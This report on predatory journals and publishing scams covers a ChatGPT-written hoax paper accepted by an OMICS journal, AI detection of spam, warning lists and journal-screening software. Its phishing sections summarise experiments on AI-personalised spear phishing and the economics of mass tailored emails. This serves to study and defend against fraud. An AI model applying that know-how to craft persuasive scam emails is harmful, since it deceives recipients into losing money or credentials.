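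### A nonsense paper for an obstetrics journal

In August 2025 the *Clinical Journal of Obstetrics and Gynecology* invited Pascual Diago, who trains mathematics teachers at the University of Valencia, to submit a paper. The email, which Retraction Watch (2026) has posted, began "Hi Dear Doctor", called his work "a beacon of excellence" and asked for a reply within 24 hours. OMICS's software had matched Simon Chapman's surname to a topic, but nothing in this email suggested that the sender knew anything about Diago beyond his email address.

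Diago was tired of such messages and decided to find out whether anybody would read what he sent. He describes the experiment in Retraction Watch's *Forget pickles and ice cream*. ChatGPT wrote the whole manuscript, which proposed teaching algebra through obstetric metaphors. The manuscript reported that this reduced anxiety about birth by 13.7% and gave pregnant mathematicians "mild cravings for prime numbers". Diago added references to authors called Sneakydez and Cheatillo, and signed it as Pascual Chiago.

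Diago submitted the paper on 3 November. Nine days later an editor demanded his response to review comments he had never received, then sent him the comments six times. The reviewers found the paper "fairly written and interesting" and wanted him to cite several unrelated articles. He highlighted random passages in yellow, invented some more references and sent the same text back after five minutes. The journal accepted it within the hour and billed him $2,949.

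Diago didn't pay, but the journal published the paper anyway, with a DOI. The reminders, some signed "Robbie Williams", were still arriving in March 2026. One of them seems to have told him that he couldn't publish the paper elsewhere until he had withdrawn it from the journal. OMICS's authors were stuck in much the same way, so publishing first may be a way to pressure people who haven't paid. It may also be carelessness, since a reader noticed that another article in the same issue had the title of Diago's paper at the top of every page.

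The test proves that the journal's review was worthless in this instance, and the invoice leaves little doubt that it wanted the paper for the fee. The request for citations is more ambiguous. Another reader pointed out that the suggested articles all shared an author, which could mean that somebody was using the reviews to collect citations, but warned against assuming that that author had arranged it.

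In the Virginia Tech experiment, *Predatory Publication of AI-Generated Research Papers* (2024), roughly one in five of the suspected publishers also accepted papers written by ChatGPT, so a single acceptance is less likely to be a fluke. The experiment shows that some journals publish AI papers submitted by outsiders, while the false papers at GIJIR almost certainly came from inside.

One commenter, who identified as an editor, objected that Diago had broken publishing ethics himself by using a false name and a fake paper, and threatened to send his name to every publisher. Diago told the commenter to include his account of the experiment, since more than one editor would find it very amusing. The paper spread beyond the journal when OpenAlex, an open catalogue of research, indexed it and recorded its citations of two real articles. WHSLA (2026), a blog by health librarians in Wisconsin,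 found that Elicit, an AI tool that summarises scientific literature, presented it as a genuine study of 60 pregnant mathematicians and 60 gynaecology students.

On 16 March 2026 two other gynaecology journals wrote to Dr Pascual Chiago and asked for an article.

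## How much of the unsolicited mail is written by AI, and does it work better

Researchers were deleting invitations like the one sent to Pascual Diago long before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Generative AI could have made the problem worse by leading senders to send more mail or more personal mail, by getting more people to pay, or by increasing each victim's losses. Evidence for one of these effects doesn't establish the others. For example, a sender who doubles the number of emails may not find more victims, and a better compliment in the first paragraph doesn't necessarily persuade anyone to pay.

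### How much mail researchers and authors get

In the most recent count of academic mail, a small one, Goodland, Jones and Subhan (2026, *Unwelcome invitations*) asked 13 bioscientists to forward every predatory email they received over two months. They forwarded 1,248. Journals sent 55.8% and conferences 17.5%, and the rest offered seats on editorial boards, book deals or vanity publishing. Eight of the 13 said the emails bothered them.

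That averages 96 emails each, or about 1.6 a day, though the number varied widely between people. In 2016, six years before ChatGPT, a team including Andrew Grey examined the inboxes of five academics and found 2.1 a day each, according to Times Higher Education. Unsubscribing reduced the flow for only about a month. The two counts give no sign that AI has increased the volume of academic spam, but they cover only 18 people, and the Plymouth volunteers had to forward each email themselves, so they may have missed some or grown tired of it.

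The amount of mail also depends heavily on who receives it. *Decoding Correlations in Predatory Business Practices and Physicians’ Strategies*, a survey of 978 physicians in 2021–22, found that 10% received no emails from predatory journals in a typical week and 27% received more than ten. The median age was 25 in the first group and 34 in the second. A study that recruited more senior people than an earlier one would therefore find more mail even if senders had not changed how much they sent.

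The broadest work on the subject, *Identifying academic spam and recommendations for dealing with it* (Fernández-Ramos, Comas-Forgas and Rodríguez-Bravo, 2026), doesn't measure growth. It reviews 29 studies that each analysed at least 50 unsolicited emails. From these it lists 33 features of the emails themselves, such as false claims about peer review, and 20 more that a recipient could check only by looking up the sender. The researchers searched the databases in December 2024, so the review can't cover research published in 2025 or 2026. Many of the emails are much older. For *You are invited to submit…* (2015), for example, Moher and Srivastava collected 311 journal invitations between April 2014 and March 2015, 79% of them from journals on a warning list kept by the American librarian Jeffrey Beall.

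The question needs a study that follows the same inboxes from before ChatGPT to the present, and nobody appears to have done one.

For authors, the evidence of a rise is stronger, although the counts are poorer. The Canadian author Allan Levine had been getting emails from supposed editors, podcasters, film producers and book clubs every day for a year or more, often three or four a day, according to *Authors fall prey to scam artists and fraudsters* (Levine, 2026). That is about 100 a month, roughly twice what the novelist Rob Greene recorded in the autumn of 2025. The Authors Guild's *Alert* (2026) reports a "noticeable uptick" without giving numbers, and says some authors now receive threats, including threats to pirate their work. This evidence is anecdotal, but most authors had received little or no such mail before, so a rise to three a day would be easy to notice.

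General spam figures are of little use here. The security company Kaspersky classed 44.99% of the world's email traffic in 2025 as spam, according to The Standard's *Kaspersky Reports 15% Growth in Malicious Email Attacks in 2025* (2026). The 15% growth in the headline refers to malicious attachments, which an invitation to publish doesn't need.

### The $1.1 billion estimate

The best-known figure for the burden on researchers is $1.1 billion a year. It comes from an article in the journal *Scientometrics* by Jaime Teixeira da Silva, Aceil Al-Khatib and Panagiotis Tsigaris, which Times Higher Education's *Dealing with spam emails ‘costs academia more than peer review’* (2020) summarises. MediaPost, a marketing news site, lists the inputs, and the sum is easy to redo:

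- A researcher receives 4.5 targeted spam emails a day and spends five seconds on each, or 22.5 seconds a day.
- Over 365 days that comes to about 2.3 hours.
- At $50 an hour, the time is worth $114.
- Anti-spam technology brings the cost to $144 per researcher.
- For 7.8 million researchers, the total is $1.12 billion.

The arithmetic is right, but researchers' time accounts for only $890 million of the total. The rest is the cost of filtering, which universities would need even if every predatory journal closed. The figure of 4.5 emails a day is an average from about a dozen studies whose results varied widely, and its 95% confidence interval is 1.9 to 7.1. If the Plymouth rate of 1.6 a day held worldwide, the time would be worth about $316 million. The estimate also assumes that researchers delete spam every day of the year, and that the five seconds a professor spends deleting an email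 is a loss to the university.

The headline comparison with peer review is also misleading, because it compares the £1.9 billion (about $2.4 billion) cost of peer review with the $2.6 billion cost of *all* the spam that academics receive. Mail aimed specifically at academics costs less than half as much as peer review.

The estimate excludes fees that researchers paid to the senders, so it can't show how many people the emails deceive. It is more useful for showing how AI could waste more of researchers' time without increasing the number of emails. If polished invitations took ten seconds to recognise instead of five, the time lost would double.

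### How researchers estimate AI's share

Emails carry no label showing whether a person or AI wrote them, so a team from Columbia University, the University of Chicago and the email security company Barracuda used AI detectors. They tested hundreds of thousands of unsolicited and malicious emails that Barracuda had caught between February 2022 and April 2025. People almost certainly wrote the emails sent before ChatGPT's release, so the share of those that a detector flags as AI is its false-positive rate. The team also had chatbots write emails, to see how many AI texts the detectors would catch.

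A researcher who knows both of a detector's error rates can correct its raw count. Suppose a detector wrongly flags 2% of human emails, catches 90% of AI emails, and flags 46% of one month's spam. Subtracting 2 from both 46 and 90, then dividing 44 by 88, gives a true AI share of 50%. The raw figure was slightly low because missed AI emails outnumbered wrongly flagged human ones.

Barracuda's *Half the spam in your inbox is generated by AI* (2025) used three detectors, and all three showed a steady rise in AI use after ChatGPT's release. The most precise one put the AI share of spam in April 2025 at 51% or more. For business email compromise, in which the sender typically asks a senior employee to transfer money, the share was only 14%.

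The method has weaknesses. The false-positive rate dates from 2022, and it will be too low for later years if people have started to write more like chatbots. The detectors also can't distinguish an email that a chatbot invented from one that a person wrote and a chatbot corrected. They are just as likely to miss AI-written emails, because they may not recognise the writing of newer models. The data also contain only emails that Barracuda caught.

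More importantly for authors and researchers, the data end in April 2025, two months before writers began sending Writer Beware the emails full of AI-written praise they had received. The 51% also covers every kind of spam, so the share for journal invitations or fake book clubs could be different. A higher AI share doesn't show that the amount of spam has grown. If spammers sent as many emails as before but had a chatbot reword half of them, the AI share would rise from zero to 50%.

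Attackers seem to have devoted much of their use of AI to rewording emails. Barracuda describes the AI emails as more formal and grammatical than the human ones but no more urgent, and found sets of near-identical messages that looked like tests of different wordings. Columbia Engineering quotes the lead author, Wei Hao, as concluding that attackers were improving the quality of their emails but not changing their strategy. In TechRepublic's *AI Now Creates 51% of Spam*, Hao's adviser, Asaf Cidon, called nearly all earlier research on the question "extremely anecdotal and speculative."

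Companies that sell security products often make stronger claims. In its annual email security report, covered in ITPro's *'AI-generated phishing became the baseline' for hackers last year*, Kaseya claims that AI now writes malicious emails by default. That could be true by 2026, but for business email compromise the share would have had to rise very quickly from 14%.

The emails to authors are an exception to Hao's conclusion, since personal praise is their strategy. Nobody has run AI detectors on a large collection of these emails, but there is more direct evidence that chatbots write them. Some senders have left in unfilled placeholders and, in one case, the chatbot's advice on when to ask for money.

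Academic invitations seem to have changed less. An October 2026 article for Malaysian family doctors, *Journal indexation and predatory publishing*, warns that poor language and crude websites no longer reliably identify a predatory journal, because AI can produce polished ones. A month later, *Predatory publishing in radiology* still told young researchers to look for odd formatting, grammatical mistakes and emails that don't mention their name. Neither article counts any emails, but the radiology advice fits the August 2025 message that began "Hi Dear Doctor" and led Diago to write his nonsense paper.

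### Whether tailored emails get more clicks

No one has run an experiment on invitations to publish. The nearest evidence comes from tests of phishing emails, which try to get the recipient to click a link or give away a password. Phishing tailored to one person is called spear phishing.

*A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest test of AI-tailored phishing, conducted at the Technical University of Braunschweig in Germany. A program searched the web for each employee's email address, summarised what it found and wrote an email from a suitable invented sender. Most of these emails were about conferences, research collaborations and seminars, and closely resembled the mail that predatory publishers send. For comparison, other staff got a single form email written by a person or a chatbot. A senior researcher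 also tailored 100 emails by hand, with five minutes to read about each person and two to write.

| Email | Delivered | Clicked | Click rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tailored by AI | 3,177 | 330 | 10.4% |
| Tailored by hand | 99 | 24 | 24.2% |
| Form email written by AI | 1,735 | 65 | 3.7% |
| Form email written by a person | 1,918 | 79 | 4.1% |

Czybik and colleagues give the first rate as 10.0% because they divided by emails sent, whereas the other rows use emails delivered. They conclude that AI tailoring almost tripled the click rate.

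That probably overstates the effect of tailoring. The program could tailor an email only if the employee had left some trace online, so most of the people who got a form email had no such trace. About 600 employees who did have one also got a form email, which allows a fairer comparison. Between 3.3% and 7.6% of them clicked, depending on the group, for an average of about 6%. Compared with that average, tailoring raised clicks by about three quarters. The emails also differed in subject, since the form email written by a person was a password warning much like those in the university's earlier training.

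Other features of the experiment kept all the rates down. The university had told staff that a phishing exercise was coming, and the program used small models that ran on a single graphics card and were far weaker than the best of the time. The program did no better with more information about a person. Employees with the longest online profiles clicked about half as often as the rest, apparently because the models kept less closely to the facts when they had many to choose from. An author's book page might cause less trouble, since it is short and covers one subject.

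A smaller experiment found that phishing emails written by AI had the same click rate as those written by human experts. Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models’ ability to automate spear phishing*, recruited 101 people, mostly through American university mailing lists and flyers, and offered them a $5 gift card. The click rate was 12% for ordinary phishing emails, 54% for emails by human experts, 54% for emails by AI alone and 56% for AI emails that a person had checked.

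Each group had only about 25 people, so the true rate for AI alone could be anywhere from 35% to 71%, and its tie with the experts may be due to chance. A formatting error also expanded the link in 11 of the 24 expert emails, and 72% of those recipients clicked. Of the other 13 recipients, five (38%) clicked. The participants had signed up to receive "targeted marketing emails" and named their field in advance, so they had reason to open a message about it. That probably explains why they clicked five times as often as the staff in Braunschweig.

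The models have clearly improved, however. In an earlier experiment by the same group, which Czybik and colleagues summarise, AI emails reached at most 44%, while emails written by people reached up to 79%. In the newer experiment, the researchers would have sent 71% of the AI emails unchanged, compared with 25% in 2023. Both experiments used models much less capable than those on sale in December 2026.

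The two studies reached different conclusions about whether AI writes as persuasively as a skilled person, but both found that a tailored AI email gets more clicks than a form letter. The comparison with form letters matters more for mass mailers, who could never have paid a skilled person to spend seven minutes on each address.

### Why a click is not a payment

Phishing tests measure whether the recipient clicks. *Lateral Phishing With Large Language Models* (2024), which used emails that appeared to come from inside the recipient's own organisation, also counted how many people then entered data on the page that opened. Of 684 people who got an AI-written email, 87 clicked and 35 entered data, so three in five of those who clicked went no further, even though typing in a password costs nothing. The email from a fake book club usually has no link, and the scam succeeds only if the author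 replies, keeps up a correspondence and then sends money to a stranger.

Heiding and colleagues acknowledge that there is no credible estimate of how often a click turns into money, so they use figures from ordinary online marketing, where between 0.6% and 7.9% of clicks lead to a sale, with a median of 2.35%. Multiplying the median by their click rate of 54% implies that 1.3% of the people who receive an AI email will pay. That rate can't be right for the emails to authors, because someone who gets as many as Levine does would be paying more than once a month.

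The rates don't carry over to authors partly because the experiments sent each person one email, while authors get many and learn what they look like. The staff in Braunschweig may also have learned to recognize such emails. In two exercises in 2024, 5.3% and 7.0% of them clicked on a false password warning. In the later experiment, 4.1% clicked on a similar email, although holidays and unused accounts may explain part of the drop.

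The experiments support the claim that AI can make an unsolicited email more persuasive at first sight, but they can't show that more people now pay. For the publishing scams themselves, the only evidence is complaints, and most people who write to Writer Beware have recognised the scam and paid nothing.

### What the FBI records

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center received 1,008,597 complaints in 2025 and recorded losses of nearly $21 billion, according to HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025*. Its annual report included a section on AI for the first time, covering 22,364 complaints and nearly $893 million in losses, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Over $17bn Lost to Cyber Fraud in the Last Year, Warns FBI*. That is about 2% of the complaints and 4% of the money. These are the first such figures, so they can't yet show a trend.

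*AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* (iTnews) attributes $632 million of the AI losses to investment scams, leaving about $260 million for every other kind of fraud. The FBI thinks the AI figures may be too low. They include only complaints that mention AI, and someone who paid a fake book-club organiser may never have suspected that a chatbot wrote the messages.

Authors' losses are hard to find in these statistics anyway. The FBI sorts complaints by type of crime, such as phishing, extortion or investment fraud, not by the victim's occupation. Publishing scams are also a tiny share of the total. PageTurner took about $7 million a year, roughly one three-thousandth of the losses recorded in 2025.

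The average loss in an AI-related complaint was about $40,000. No publicly reported loss from the AI-written emails to authors comes close to that, and most are well below what PageTurner typically took from a victim. On present evidence, AI has not made individual losses in publishing scams larger. Total losses could still be rising if enough people are paying small sums, and complaints are the only way to find out. The Authors Guild urges authors to file complaints with the FBI because a scheme with many reports is more likely to be investigated.

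### How few people have to pay

A sender breaks even when the share of recipients who pay equals the cost of one email divided by the income from one victim. The following example assumes that each victim pays $300 once, that the sender keeps all of it, and that addresses, sending and answering replies cost nothing.

Tailoring an email by hand costs $1 if the writer spends 27 minutes on it and earns $2.25 an hour, the world average wage that Heiding and colleagues use. In the same example, the assumed cost of an email written by a chatbot is half a cent. Julian Hazell generated emails to more than 600 British members of parliament in 2023, and *A Lightweight Defense Mechanism against Next Generation of Phishing Emails* (2026) puts the cost at under a cent each. The two newer experiments cost more because their programs also searched the web and wrote a profile of each person.

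| Cost of one tailored email | Basis | Share who must pay | Emails per victim |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | 27 minutes of labour | 0.33% | 300 |
| 5 cents | Heiding and colleagues, including one cent for fresh web domains | 0.017% | 6,000 |
| 3 cents | Czybik and colleagues | 0.01% | 10,000 |
| Half a cent | Text from a chatbot only | 0.0017% | 60,000 |

At half a cent per email, 60,000 emails cost $300, which a sender can recover from a single customer. A large volume of such mail therefore doesn't show that it works well, since the volume could grow even while the success rate fell.

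Few senders will reach the bottom row. Some apparently paste each email together by hand, and a minute of that at $2.25 an hour costs almost 4 cents, which brings the figure back to about one victim in 7,000. Heiding and colleagues estimate that automating the job takes 260 hours of an engineer's time, or $16,120. If only 0.6% of clicks produced money, their program would have to email almost 46,000 people before it paid better than an ordinary job at the world average wage. They add that profits may shrink as people adapt.

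The least realistic assumption is that answering replies costs nothing. Suppose that one in 20 people who reply eventually pays $300, so each reply is worth $15 on average. A thread of 20 emails, at 15 minutes each, takes five hours and costs $11.25. That leaves $3.75 per reply to cover the first emails at $1 each, so more than a quarter of recipients would have to reply. With a chatbot drafting each answer in a minute and a half, the thread costs about $1.13, and the sender breaks even if about one in 2,800 recipients replies. Making the conversation cheaper therefore changes the business at least as much as making the first emails cheaper.

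Predatory journals are in a different position because they could already send form letters for next to nothing and had no conversation to pay for. Tailoring each email for 3 cents would be worthwhile only if it brought in enough extra authors. Suppose it raised the number who pay by three quarters, as it did with clicks in Braunschweig. A journal that charges $500 would then gain only if its form letter already brought in at least one paying author per 12,500 emails. At $2,949, the price on Diago's invoice, the threshold would be about one per 74,000. A journal that still writes "Hi Dear Doctor" may get fewer paying authors than that, or it may never have tried anything else.

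## Warning lists, journal-screening software and their errors

Few people who receive a flattering invitation have time to investigate the sender, so librarians, writers' organisations and companies do some of this for them. They publish warning lists of deceptive publishers, lists of approved journals, and questions to ask before submitting. Computer scientists have also built software that scores journals. Any of these methods can miss a fake or wrongly flag an honest publisher, and reducing one kind of error usually increases the other.

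### Beall's list

Jeffrey Beall, a librarian at the University of Colorado Denver, started the best-known warning list in 2008, after journals he had doubts about kept inviting him to join their editorial boards. The list included 18 publishers in 2011 and 923 in 2016. In *Predatory journals* (2023), Richtig, Berger and colleagues counted 1,162 publishers and 1,289 stand-alone journals in the final version.

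Over the 12 months from April 2018, researchers visited every website on Beall's list. The 755 publishers whose sites still worked offered 22,677 journals, an average of 30 each, and one publisher had 1,215. With stand-alone journals added and duplicates removed, the list covered 21,735 titles. When Beall listed a publisher, he was in effect warning people about every journal it owned, good or bad.

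In *Predatory publishing lists*, a review of ten warning lists, Kakamad, Mustafa and colleagues (2026) count 27 criteria in Beall's list. Beall looked for false claims about indexing and impact factors, secrecy about editorial practices, invented editorial boards, promises of very fast review, and articles outside a journal's stated field. Anyone can check whether PubMed indexes a journal, but deciding whether a promised review is too fast takes judgement, and Beall largely relied on his own. Critics objected particularly to his listing of Frontiers, a large Swiss publisher. Frontiers published more articles between 2011 and 2018 than any other publisher on the list, so the disputed decision affected 115,494 articles.

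The journalist John Bohannon, who caught two OMICS journals accepting flawed papers, provided the best early test of Beall's judgement. He sent similar papers to 304 open-access journals, of which 157 accepted them, 98 rejected them and the rest made no decision. Among the publishers on Beall's list that reached a decision, 82% accepted the paper. On this evidence, most of them deserved suspicion, but nearly one in five correctly rejected the paper.

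Critics also accused Beall of bias against publishers in poorer countries. In 2015 the librarians Monica Berger and Jill Cirasella argued that imperfect English and a mostly non-Western editorial board do not make a journal predatory. A small scholarly society in Nigeria or India may have a crude website because it has no money for a better one.

The location of the listed journals doesn't settle whether the lists are biased. Richtig and colleagues found that 38.8% of the journals they could trace were registered in the United States, 30.0% in India and 4.9% in Pakistan. But a publisher can register in one country and work in another, as OMICS did, and a large Indian share would not prove bias if Indian publishers behaved worse. In Bohannon's test, Indian journals accepted the paper 64 times and rejected it 15, while American journals accepted it 29 times and rejected it 26.

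Beall mostly replied to his critics by attacking them. He blamed the open-access movement, the publishing industry and academic librarians for tolerating predatory publishers. That doesn't answer the objection, since a criterion can be unfair to poor publishers whatever its critics' motives.

In 2013, OMICS threatened to sue Beall for $1 billion, but it never did. Beall took the list offline in January 2017 without giving a reason. Kakamad and colleagues think legal challenges were the likely cause. Later that year, Beall wrote that he had been under intense pressure from his university and feared for his job, but the university had said the closure was his own decision. Anonymous successors have kept a version online, and by December 2024 it had grown to 1,362 publishers and 1,529 stand-alone journals.

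### The paid list, the approved list and the list of clones

Cabells, an American company, launched a warning list in June 2017 with some early advice from Beall. It used more than 60 criteria at first, according to *How reliable and useful is Cabell's Blacklist* (2020), and now uses 74. The list, called Predatory Reports, names journals individually, which avoids condemning a whole publisher. Only subscribers can see it, and individual researchers can't subscribe. Kakamad and colleagues found no information about discounts for institutions in poorer countries, where many of the researchers targeted by predatory journals work.

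The Directory of Open Access Journals (DOAJ) instead lists journals that meet its standards. It began in 2003 and had almost 14,000 journals in 2019, according to *Open access publishers*. More than 100 volunteers from nearly 50 countries review journals for it. Lius's *AI Helps Flag Potentially Problematic Journals for the First Time* quotes the computer scientist Daniel Acuña, who considers these reviews the best available but says DOAJ "cannot move really fast".

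A listing in the Directory of Open Access Journals (DOAJ) doesn't prove that a journal isn't predatory, although *Open access publishers* treats it as proof. In Bohannon's test, 45% of the DOAJ publishers that reached a decision accepted the flawed paper. The directory then tightened its rules and made every journal reapply, but Richtig and colleagues still found 224 journals from Beall's list there in 2018.

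A journal's absence from DOAJ is even weaker evidence that it is predatory. Of the 418 African open-access journals studied in *Discoverability of African Journals by Google Scholar and Inclusion in Scopus*, only 9.32% were in the directory. *Aletheia-Probe* (Florath, 2026) describes a free program that checks journals against many databases at once, and acknowledges that DOAJ, Beall's list and Scopus all favour English-language journals and Western institutions. Leaving a poor university's journal off an approved list can do damage similar to labelling it predatory if employers reward only publication in listed journals.

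Neither kind of list works well against a hijacked journal, since the fake uses the name of a legitimate one. Retraction Watch and the researcher Anna Abalkina maintain the Hijacked Journal Checker to identify these fakes, which they find by examining journals' archives, website templates and indexing patterns.

| List | What it contains | Latest count |
|---|---|---|
| Successor to Beall's list | Suspect publishers and journals | 1,362 publishers and 1,529 journals |
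| Cabells' Predatory Reports | Suspect journals, for subscribers | Over 20,000 |
| Kscien's list, from an Iraqi research organisation | Suspect publishers and journals | 1,268 publishers and 1,700 journals |
| Directory of Open Access Journals | Approved journals | Over 22,000 |
| Hijacked Journal Checker | Clones of real journals | 455 |

The sizes are not directly comparable, because an entry for a publisher can stand for hundreds of journals.

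### How far the lists agree

*Unveiling the Predators* (Šamárek and Martinek, 2025) reproduces a comparison of two warning lists and two approved lists that found 72 journals one compiler considered predatory and another considered legitimate. *Citations and metrics of journals discontinued from Scopus for publication concerns* checked warning lists for 317 journals that the database Scopus had dropped. The updated version of Beall's list covered 76.6% of them, by listing either the journal or its publisher, and Cabells' list covered 22.7%. Cabells was reviewing another 9%, and its list has grown since, but a library that relied on it then would have missed most of these journals.

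Florath (2026), in *Measuring Citations to Predatory Journals at Scale*, tested nine free warning lists on the references in papers posted to the preprint server arXiv in 2025. Of 8.7 million references, 5,911 matched an entry on at least one list, and 60% of those matched an entry on only one list. Florath then excluded each list in turn and checked whether the screening software still classified the journal as predatory from the remaining evidence, which included the other lists, databases of legitimate journals and publication records.

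The verdict held for 98.0% of the matches with Kscien's list of publishers, 63.6% of those with Beall's list, 19.8% of those with an Algerian government list, and none of those with three small lists. Florath stresses that these figures measure agreement, not accuracy. The lists also copy one another. Four of the ten lists in the review by Kakamad and colleagues cite Beall's list as their main source, so three lists that name the same journal may all be repeating one librarian's decision from 2014.

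The total also depends on which lists a researcher consults. Florath's main count was 2,197 references to predatory journals. It would rise to 6,056 if the software also counted references to the 4,352 journals that DOAJ has removed for failing to follow its best practice, although a journal can break those rules without deceiving anybody.

Matching journals by name also causes errors. The Algerian list includes a *Journal of Scientific Computing*, and 1,719 references to the respected journal of that name matched the entry. An archived copy of the listed website shows a different serial number, so the list's compilers were apparently warning about a clone. In this case other evidence outweighed the list entry, but Florath found that 19.6% of all the references the software first labelled predatory rested on a record for a different journal with the same or a similar name. A researcher who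 types a title into a warning list can make the same mistake, and should also compare the serial number and web address.

Compilers seldom explain how an honest journal can get off their lists. Only one of the ten lists in the 2026 review had clear rules for removing an entry, and six did not state how often they were updated. Only Kscien's list was updated daily, but several of the reviewers work for Kscien.

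### Checklists

DOAJ and several publishing organisations started the Think. Check. Submit. campaign in 2015 to help researchers judge journals for themselves. Its checklist covers whether colleagues know the journal, whether the publisher is easy to contact, whether the site explains peer review and fees, and whether the researcher recognises the editors. Researchers can use it on brand-new journals, and it can't defame a publisher because it doesn't label any journal predatory.

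Its weakness is that many of the answers come from the journal's own website. Someone who checked OMICS this way would have found the names of famous scientists, the PubMed logo and, on the main site, a page about charges. It is more useful to ask a colleague, or to write to one of the editors at the address on the editor's university website, because the publisher doesn't control their replies.

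There is little evidence that checklists lead people to the right decision. Florath cites a systematic review that found 93 checklists. Most took five minutes or less to complete, and none came with figures on whether two users would reach the same answer. Another study looked at four checklists that the review had rated as evidence-based and found that nobody had tested their reliability or validity.

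### How the authors' watchdogs gather evidence

Book authors have no equivalent of DOAJ, and the warnings they can consult come mostly from three organisations. Writer Beware starts with material from writers, such as emails, contracts and receipts, and Victoria Strauss then checks the company's claims against public records. Its complaints database includes hundreds of company names, although Writer Beware reports that the vast majority are used for versions of the same few frauds.

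Writer Beware's *Failing the Reality Check* shows how to investigate a suspicious organization, using the example of the Independent Literary Recognition Guild, which claimed to police the publishing industry and even had a form for reporting scams. The guild claimed to date from 1986, but its web domain was 59 days old, its Delaware registration was from October 2024, and its British company had been dissolved in 2023. A reverse image search traced a photograph on its history page to Czechoslovakia in the 1970s. Its supposed president was the novelist Hilary Mantel, who had died two years earlier. The company's director also ran a film business that Writer Beware already knew from complaints about $10,000 screenplays.

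The guild sold magazine advertisements for up to $7,199. One writer who bought a smaller advertisement received a digital "Golden Seal of Excellence" but no evidence that it had appeared. Strauss asked the guild to explain and got no answer.

Readers can repeat most of these checks themselves, which makes Strauss's conclusions easier to trust than an unexplained entry on a list. But she learns of a company only when somebody tells her about it, so a company's absence from the blog doesn't mean it is safe.

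The Authors Guild also collects reports, mainly from its members, and sorts them into book clubs, publicity, impersonation, publishing deals and threats. Its alerts mostly describe methods rather than name companies, so they stay useful when a scammer changes names. The Guild points out that every category except threats also includes genuine offers.

The Alliance of Independent Authors, a membership body for self-publishing writers, does work closer to DOAJ's. Its watchdog desk checks companies' prices, contracts and complaints against a code of standards, and publishes ratings that range from recommended to a warning to stay away. This helps writers who want to know which companies they can hire, a question Writer Beware's readers often ask. But companies that pass the alliance's vetting can become paying partner members, so it earns money from some of the businesses it recommends. DOAJ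 has a similar conflict of interest, since publishers provided 40% of its donations in 2019.

### Software that screens journals

Volunteers can review only a small number of journals a year, so Acuña, of the University of Colorado Boulder, and two colleagues, Han Zhuang and Lizheng Liang, tried to automate the first stage of review. Physics World's *Artificial intelligence could help detect ‘predatory’ journals* reports that the team trained its software on 12,869 journals in DOAJ and 2,536 that DOAJ had removed for questionable practices. A journal counted as questionable if it broke DOAJ's rules, for example by giving no information about its editors, so the category is broader than fraud.

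Acuña describes three groups of features in an interview with Beadle, in *AI Helps Spot 1,000 “Questionable” Journals*:

- The content of the website, including whether it lists an editorial board and whether those people appear in databases of scientists.
- The design and code of the website, since some companies reuse the same code when they launch a replacement journal.
- Publication patterns, such as the number of articles, the authors' affiliations and how often they cite themselves.

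Many websites block automated visits, so for the large scan the team relied mainly on publication patterns. The software screened 15,191 open-access journals and flagged 1,437. The team estimated that 1,092 of the flagged journals were questionable and 345 were not, and that the software had missed about 1,780 other questionable journals. These are estimates because experts reviewed only some of the flagged journals, and it was not feasible to investigate every journal the software had not flagged.

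If the estimates are right, the collection contained about 2,870 questionable journals and the software caught 38% of them, so the lack of a flag doesn't show that a journal is safe. The software is much more useful for deciding which journals to investigate. About 76% of the flagged journals were questionable, compared with 19% of the whole collection, so a reviewer who checked flagged journals would find four times as many problems for the same effort as one who chose journals at random.

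Acuña told Beadle that the false positive rate was about 24%, which is the share of flagged journals that were honest. The software flagged 345 of roughly 12,300 honest journals, or 2.8%. Statisticians usually call this second figure the false positive rate, and confusing the two can make the software look much worse or much better than it is.

Institut Pasteur's *L’intelligence artificielle peut-elle aider à détecter les revues aux pratiques discutables* (2025) reports that the 345 errors were mostly discontinued journals, book series, and the journals of small learned societies with little presence online. Beall's critics had also worried about small societies. The software treats it as a warning sign when a paper's last author, often the senior one, has few well-cited papers, which may count against journals that serve researchers in countries whose work gets little attention elsewhere.

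Users can adjust how readily the software flags a journal. Acuña compares the strictest setting to airport security, which stops many innocent travellers to catch every dangerous one. A looser setting flags fewer honest journals but misses more bad ones. Acuña recommends that people make the final decision. His company, ReviewerZero AI, sells access to the software, a commercial interest he has disclosed.

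### The tool that distrusted the *Financial Times* list

An earlier program did far worse, although it had looked more accurate in its developers' tests. *An open automation system for predatory journal detection* (Chen, Su and colleagues, 2023) describes a free tool trained on the wording of 833 blacklisted websites and 1,213 approved ones. In those tests, the best version recognised about 98% of the predatory sites.

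Jaime Teixeira da Silva and colleagues then tried the tool on the 50 leading business journals that the *Financial Times* uses to rank business schools. Šamárek and Martinek report that it marked 44 of them (88%) as suspected predatory journals. In a larger trial, it marked all 4,756 Elsevier journals as suspect but passed about 7% of 705 OMICS titles. It also marked *Scientific Reports*, the journal that had published the tool, as suspect, though the result changed within about two weeks.

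The developers had tested the tool on websites from the same lists they used to train it. A high score showed that it could tell those lists apart, which is easier than recognising an unfamiliar kind of honest journal. Nobody has established exactly which words misled it. Large commercial publishers also advertise impact factors, editorial boards and quick decisions, so their websites may resemble the blacklisted ones more than a university society's page does. Chen and colleagues warned that the results were for reference and not final judgements, but the tool gave users a label without reasons, so they had no easy way to spot a mistake.

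### Why a fairly accurate tool accuses many honest journals

Even a much better tool would wrongly flag many honest journals if predatory ones were rare. Suppose that software catches 95% of predatory journals and wrongly flags 5% of honest ones, and that a librarian runs it on 10,000 journals, 1% of them predatory. The software would catch 95 of the 100 predatory journals but also flag 495 of the 9,900 honest ones, so 84% of the 590 flagged journals would be honest.

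| Predatory journals in 10,000 | Predatory journals flagged | Honest journals flagged | Share of flagged journals that are honest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 (20%) | 1,900 | 400 | 17% |
| 500 (5%) | 475 | 475 | 50% |
| 100 (1%) | 95 | 495 | 84% |

The software is equally accurate in every row. Only the number of honest journals that it can be wrong about has changed.

The Colorado software would have the same problem. In a collection where 19% of journals were questionable, 24% of its flags were wrong. If only 1% of 10,000 journals were questionable and its error rates stayed the same, it would catch 38 of the 100 questionable journals and wrongly flag about 277 of the other 9,900, so 88% of its flags would be wrong.

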